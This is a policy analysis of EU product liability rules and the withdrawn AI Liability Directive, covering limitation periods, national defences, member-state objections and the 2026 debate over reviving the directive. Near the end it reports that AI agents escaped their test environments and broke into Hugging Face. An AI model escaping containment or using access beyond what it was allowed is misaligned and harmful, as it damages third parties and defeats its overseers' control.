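The ten-year limit is harsh on people whose illness takes longer to appear. The Commission proposed extending it to 15 years for slow-emerging injuries. The Council wanted 20 years, a figure some accounts wrongly attribute to the Commission, and Parliament wanted 30. The final figure is 25, halfway between the Council's and Parliament's. Someone who falls ill 22 years after the product went on the market, and who could not have sued within the first ten, can therefore still bring a claim that would have expired under the Council's mandate.

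Parliament wanted to require these claimants to show that they had exercised "all due care", but the final text omits this requirement. The Council added a rule that preserves a claim if proceedings start before the 25 years end, even if the case continues past that deadline. The 25-year period covers only personal injury, so it does not help someone who discovers damaged property or data after ten years.

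Under Parliament's draft, the ten-year period ran from the last update that caused the damage, but ordinary updates did not restart it. It is hard to see how courts could have applied both rules. Under the final text, the period restarts only when a substantially modified product goes on the market or into service. A faulty routine update in year eleven may therefore leave an injured person without a claim, unless a court treats the update as a product in its own right.

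### National exceptions to the development-risk defence

The development-risk defence, now in Article 11(1)(e), depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, not on what the manufacturer happened to know.

The 1985 Directive let governments remove this defence. The Commission proposed ending that option, and Parliament's mandate did not restore it, so manufacturers would have had the defence in every member state. The Council wanted to keep the option, and on 7 December Parliament was still checking the Council's text. The final Article 18 is almost identical to the Council's version. Of the three hard points, this is the one on which governments most clearly got what they wanted.

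To keep existing exceptions, governments need only notify the Commission within 24 months of the directive's entry into force, by early December 2026. New or amended exceptions must be limited to specific categories of products, serve a public interest and be proportionate. The government must also wait up to six months for the Commission's non-binding opinion. A government could in principle use this route to remove the defence for certain AI systems.

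Finland and Luxembourg used the old option for all products, Spain used it for food and medicines, and France used it for products derived from the human body. These are the main exceptions that governments can now carry over into their new laws. Spain therefore had a national rule at stake when it chaired the final talks. Governments had already adopted the Council's position while Sweden held the presidency, so Spain's role as chair does not explain that position.

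The defence may be weak for software even where it remains. Parliament wanted to judge the state of knowledge at the time of the last update. The presidency considered this unnecessary because the text already referred to the period in which the product is within the manufacturer's control, which lasts as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. If researchers discover a type of flaw three years after a sale, a manufacturer that can still send a fix will struggle to argue that nobody could have known about it.

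The Commission and Parliament wanted to give governments 12 months to write the directive into national law. The Council wanted 24 months, with the rules applying after 30, and the negotiators agreed on 24 months for both deadlines. By September 2026, three of the 27 countries (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished.

### The boiler under all four texts

Suppose a firm with 20 employees makes an AI module that controls a home boiler. The boiler manufacturer installs the module and authorises the firm to send updates. A faulty update causes the boiler to overheat and burn its owner, and the module to wipe family files from a connected storage drive. The family has no back-up and never used the files for work, and replacing them would cost €600.

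| Text | Who is liable | Burns | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission's proposal | Boiler manufacturer and small firm | Medical costs and lost income; pain and suffering left to national law | €600 |
| Parliament's mandate | Boiler manufacturer only | Same as the Commission | Nothing, because the loss is below €1,000 |
| Council's mandate | Boiler manufacturer and small firm | Medical costs and lost income, plus pain and suffering where national law allows it | €600 |
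| Final directive | Boiler manufacturer and small firm | Same as the Council | €600 |

The owner probably would not need the presumption for complex cases to claim for the burns. A boiler that burns someone in ordinary use has obviously malfunctioned, and burns are typical of overheating. The claim for the lost files is harder to prove, because the owner would have to show that the update caused the loss, and the manufacturer's logs could be decisive.

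Under the final directive, the owner can claim the full amount from either company, but can collect it only once. If the boiler manufacturer pays, it can try to recover the money from the small firm under national law, unless it waived that right in their contract. The owner cannot claim for the boiler itself under any of the four texts and would have to rely on other legal grounds, such as the contract with the seller.

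## Why the companion AI Liability Directive was withdrawn

The European Commission's proposed *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have helped some people whom the 2024 Directive leaves out, such as job applicants rejected by a biased hiring program. It would have made existing fault-based claims easier to prove when an AI system was involved, without creating a new right to compensation. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence and could have presumed part of the causal link.

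### Disclosure and the presumption of causation

Article 3 would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk AI system, or the organisation using it, to disclose evidence about the system if it was suspected of causing damage. "High-risk" is the AI Act's category for systems that do sensitive work, such as screening job applicants, or that serve as safety parts in certain products. People who had not yet sued could also apply for an order if the company had already refused to give them the evidence and they had enough facts to make a claim plausible. If a defendant disobeyed an order during a lawsuit, the court would presume the breach of duty that the claimant wanted the evidence to prove.

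Article 4 dealt with causation. In an AI case the claimant has to connect the defendant's fault to the system's output, and then the output to the damage. The presumption covered only the link between fault and output, and it had three conditions:

1. The defendant was at fault because it breached a legal duty directly intended to protect against the damage that occurred. The claimant had to prove this, unless the court presumed it because the defendant had withheld evidence.
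2. It was reasonably likely that the fault influenced the system's output, or its failure to produce one. Forgetting to register with an authority, for example, would not count.
3. The claimant proved that the output, or the lack of one, caused the damage.

Suppose an employer feeds a hiring program data that the program's instructions prohibit. A rejected applicant would have to prove that the employer broke the instructions, persuade the court that the bad data probably affected the result, and prove that the result caused a loss. The court would then presume that the bad data led to the rejection. According to the European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022), the employer could rebut this presumption by proving that something else caused the damage.

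The rest of Article 4 narrowed the presumption. Against the provider of a high-risk system, only five breaches of the AI Act counted as fault: poor training data, too little transparency, no effective human oversight, inadequate accuracy or security, and failure to correct or recall the system immediately. In high-risk cases, the presumption did not apply if the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably get enough evidence and expertise to prove the causal link. For all other AI systems, it applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove. People using AI privately were mostly exempt.

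The proposed AI Liability Directive was cautious. The European Commission had considered adding strict liability and compulsory insurance for certain risky uses of AI, but it postponed the question to a review five years after the transposition deadline. Most businesses that answered its consultation had called strict liability disproportionate.

### Claims that the 2024 Directive does not help

The European Commission's *Commission Services analysis of the links* (July 2024) explained to governments how the two liability laws would fit together. The examples below come from that paper.

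| Claim | 2024 Directive | AI Liability Directive |
|---|---|---|
| A street-cleaning robot injures a child, and the parents sue its manufacturer | Covered, without proof of fault | Would have helped if the manufacturer was at fault |
| The parents sue the cleaning company that runs the robot | Not covered | Would have helped if the company was at fault |
| The robot damages a car owned by a small firm or the police | Not covered, because only individuals can claim | Would have helped |
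| An insurer's pricing program discriminates against a customer, who pays too much | Not covered, because the loss is purely economic | Would have helped against the program's provider or the insurer, whichever was at fault |

The AI Liability Directive's biggest addition would probably have been claims against organisations that use AI, since the 2024 Product Liability Directive mostly covers those who make and supply products. But recital 15 of the proposal excluded cases in which the AI system only advised a person who then acted. Belgium objected to this in the Council of the EU's *Comments from Member States*, a collection of written responses from October 2024. Citing the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, it warned that companies could have staff "rubberstamp" the output. An employer whose recruiter clicked to confirm every rejection the AI recommended might have avoided liability under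 the proposal.

### Axel Voss and the research service's assessment

The proposal, which Reynders's justice department had handled, barely moved during the rest of his term. Parliament gave it to the Legal Affairs Committee, with Axel Voss, a German member of the EPP, as rapporteur. Voss had also led Parliament's 2020 resolution on strict liability for AI operators, so the Commission's proposal contained much less than he had once wanted. According to *AI liability directive*, an entry in the European Parliament's legislative tracker, work stopped until the EU had adopted the AI Act, from which the proposal took its definitions.

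LexisNexis' *EU AI Liability Directive in doubt* (2024) reported in June that governments and Parliament both doubted the need for the law, and that most governments wanted to wait for a study Parliament had ordered. In July, the European Commission circulated its *Updated version in light of changes in the AI Act* (2024), which Austria said contained only minimal changes.

The study appeared on 19 September. Voss's committee had requested it from Parliament's in-house researchers, and the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) found that the Commission had explored too few policy options and had cut short its analysis of the costs and benefits of strict liability. It made three main recommendations:

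- extend the directive to general-purpose AI, other "high-impact" systems and software;
- consider combining fault-based and strict liability;
- replace the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every member state.

Governments that had been waiting for a reason to proceed now faced a much larger project. Denmark cited the study when it advised against going beyond a rebuttable presumption. Latvia took up the study's argument for strict liability, particularly for AI systems that the AI Act prohibits.

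### What the governments objected to

France wrote that most member states, itself included, had expressed "major reservations" about continuing at a meeting on 17 May 2024. The written comments that the Council of the EU collected that October show how varied the objections were:

| Government | Position |
|---|---|
| France | Do not resume negotiations; French law can already handle these cases |
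| Austria | Very little relief for victims, and doubtful practical value beside the 2024 Directive |
| Belgium | Too complicated; rules for AI inside the product directive would probably have worked better |
| Czechia | Too early to judge without real cases; might overshadow national rules that favour victims more |
| Denmark | Cover only high-risk systems |
| Italy | Keep the presumption only if it does not become disguised strict liability |
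| Lithuania | Keep the presumption but simplify it |
| Netherlands | Supports the aims, but the conditions would make claims harder to prove in Dutch courts |
| Latvia | Consider strict liability, because victims could find fault very difficult to prove |
| Croatia | Accepts the presumption |

Some of these governments thought the proposal did too much for victims, and others thought it did too little. The Netherlands gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that bumps into a baby chair. The software may have failed to recognise the chair, or it may have recognised the chair but the steering was faulty. The claimant could not easily tell which, so could not meet the third condition, that the AI's output caused the damage. The Netherlands wanted a simpler presumption that the fault caused the damage.

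Hungary, which then held the Council presidency, tried something similar in the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion paper on the AI Liability Directive proposal* (2024), prepared for a meeting on 11 November. *Low bar for causal link in AI-related damage claims on the table* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reports that Hungary suggested making it much easier for courts to presume the causal link. This addressed the Dutch complaint but was unlikely to win over France. At the meeting, several governments questioned the directive's value, including France, Italy and Denmark, according to MLex's *EU countries voice opposition to draft European AI Liability Directive*.

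### The withdrawal in 2025

Voss defended the directive in early 2025 as a way to bring together 27 national liability laws. But he said lawmakers should consider dropping it if they could not "create added value for businesses, consumers or Member States", according to Stieffatre's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity*. He planned to publish a draft report on 4 June 2025, with a vote in the full Parliament in February 2026.

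The Commission announced in its February 2025 work programme that it would withdraw the proposal. ITPro's *The EU just shelved its AI liability directive* reports that the Commission gave "no foreseeable agreement" as its reason. The Commission also promised to assess whether to make another proposal or choose a different approach. Reynders had left office when the new Commission took over in December 2024, so the decision was not his.

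Parliament's Internal Market Committee kept working on its opinion anyway. Its rapporteur was Kosma Złotowski, the Polish ECR member who had been a shadow rapporteur on the product law. He rejected the whole text and welcomed the withdrawal, as Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads* reported. In its opinion in May, his committee called the directive premature and unnecessary and asked Voss's committee to propose rejecting it.

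Voss and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who had helped negotiate the AI Act, tried to revive the directive. They wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and two commissioners, suggesting that an updated version go into the package of simpler digital rules due at the end of 2025, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI*. A July study for the Legal Affairs Committee went further, finding that neither liability directive dealt adequately with high-risk AI and calling for a separate strict liability law, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament study recommends strict liability regime for high-risk AI systems*.

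The withdrawal became official on 6 October 2025. Parliament could have challenged it in court, but its Legal Affairs Committee voted against doing so on 3 December (Digital Policy Alert, *European Parliament’s Legal Affairs Committee rejected proposal for legal action*).

### Reluctant governments, simpler rules, industry and Washington

Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, blamed the Council when he spoke to Parliament on 22 October 2026. He described "a big reluctance by the Council" and said nobody expected the two institutions to agree soon (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*).

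The governments' comments support him. The Council needs at least 15 of the 27 governments to adopt a position by qualified majority. If France was right about the meeting in May 2024, and the governments with reservations kept them, the proposal did not have enough votes. France was not neutral, but the Austrian, Belgian and Czech comments suggest the same conclusion.

Síkela's account is still incomplete. When the Commission announced the withdrawal, neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a negotiating mandate, so they had not yet tried to reach an agreement. Poland, which had just taken over the Council presidency, wanted to continue work on the proposal. The Internal Market Committee's opinion also shows that there was resistance in Parliament as well as in the Council.

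The Commission's drive for simpler rules helps explain why it withdrew the directive when it did. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of an effort to simplify EU law and make Europe more competitive. A Commission looking for proposals to drop would naturally start with one that few governments wanted. This explanation is consistent with Síkela's, and together they probably explain most of the decision.

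Industry wanted the directive withdrawn. In July 2024, Boniface de Champris of CCIA Europe told Euronews (2024) that more AI liability rules were "likely unnecessary" after the AI Act and the product law. Thomas Boué of BSA, a software industry group, said the proposal overlapped significantly with the product law. France and Austria made much the same argument to the Council that October. Lobbyists may have persuaded them, but the overlap was easy to see, and France had already expressed reservations in May.

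The evidence for American pressure is much weaker. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of Parliament, accused the Commission in October 2026 of scrapping rules to please President Donald Trump. Trump's return to office may have made the Commission keener to cut technology rules in February 2025. But most of the governments' objections date from before he won the November 2024 election, so his administration did not cause them. Washington also does not oppose AI liability outright. By October 2026, the White House preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

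### The dispute over reviving the rules

The argument returned in 2026 after AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments. That summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes a debate over who should be responsible for harm during testing, before a company has released anything.

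Benifei argues for new rules because the AI Act allows companies to be fined but does not compensate their victims. Victims still have to prove fault and causation under national law, which is especially difficult when a system makes its own decisions. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese vice-president of the Socialist group, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked the Commission to bring the directive back. Van Sparrentak compared AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house. Nobody would call the charger innovative, she argued, and its manufacturer would have to pay. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development.

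Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish MEP who helped lead Parliament's work on amending the AI Act in 2026, replied that Europe already has a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force, so lawmakers would be adding rules before they knew whether the existing ones worked. She also argued that European developers are falling behind American and Chinese competitors, and that Europe has to lead in developing AI if it wants to shape global rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, also maintains that the AI Act is enough to address the risks from autonomous agents.

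The AI Act does give the Commission some powers to respond to AI incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed since. Those powers may prevent further incidents, but they do not provide compensation for damage already done, so Benifei's point about compensation still stands.

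Reviving the AI Liability Directive would help less than its supporters suggest. A European company whose servers are damaged by an agent that escaped during testing cannot use the 2024 Directive, because only individuals can claim under it. The AI Liability Directive might have helped the company prove causation, but its disclosure rules covered only high-risk systems, and a general-purpose model under test may not be one. Even on Voss's schedule, Parliament would have voted in February 2026, and governments would then have had two years to transpose the law. It covered only damage that occurred after that deadline, so it would not have applied to the 2026 incidents. Van Sparrentak's proposal for a new act fits those incidents better than Agius Saliba's call to restore the directive.

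Voss belongs to the centre-right, like Kokalari, but he thinks the Commission enforces the AI Act too weakly and that companies do too little to avoid losing control of their models. In the October debate he proposed an international inspection system modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before release, incident reports and liability requirements.

Síkela replied for the Commission in the same debate, after members had called for the directive's revival. He said that the Commission had supported the directive and that the AI Act and the 2024 Directive already cover certain aspects of liability. According to Soares, he offered no replacement, 20 months after the Commission had promised to consider one.
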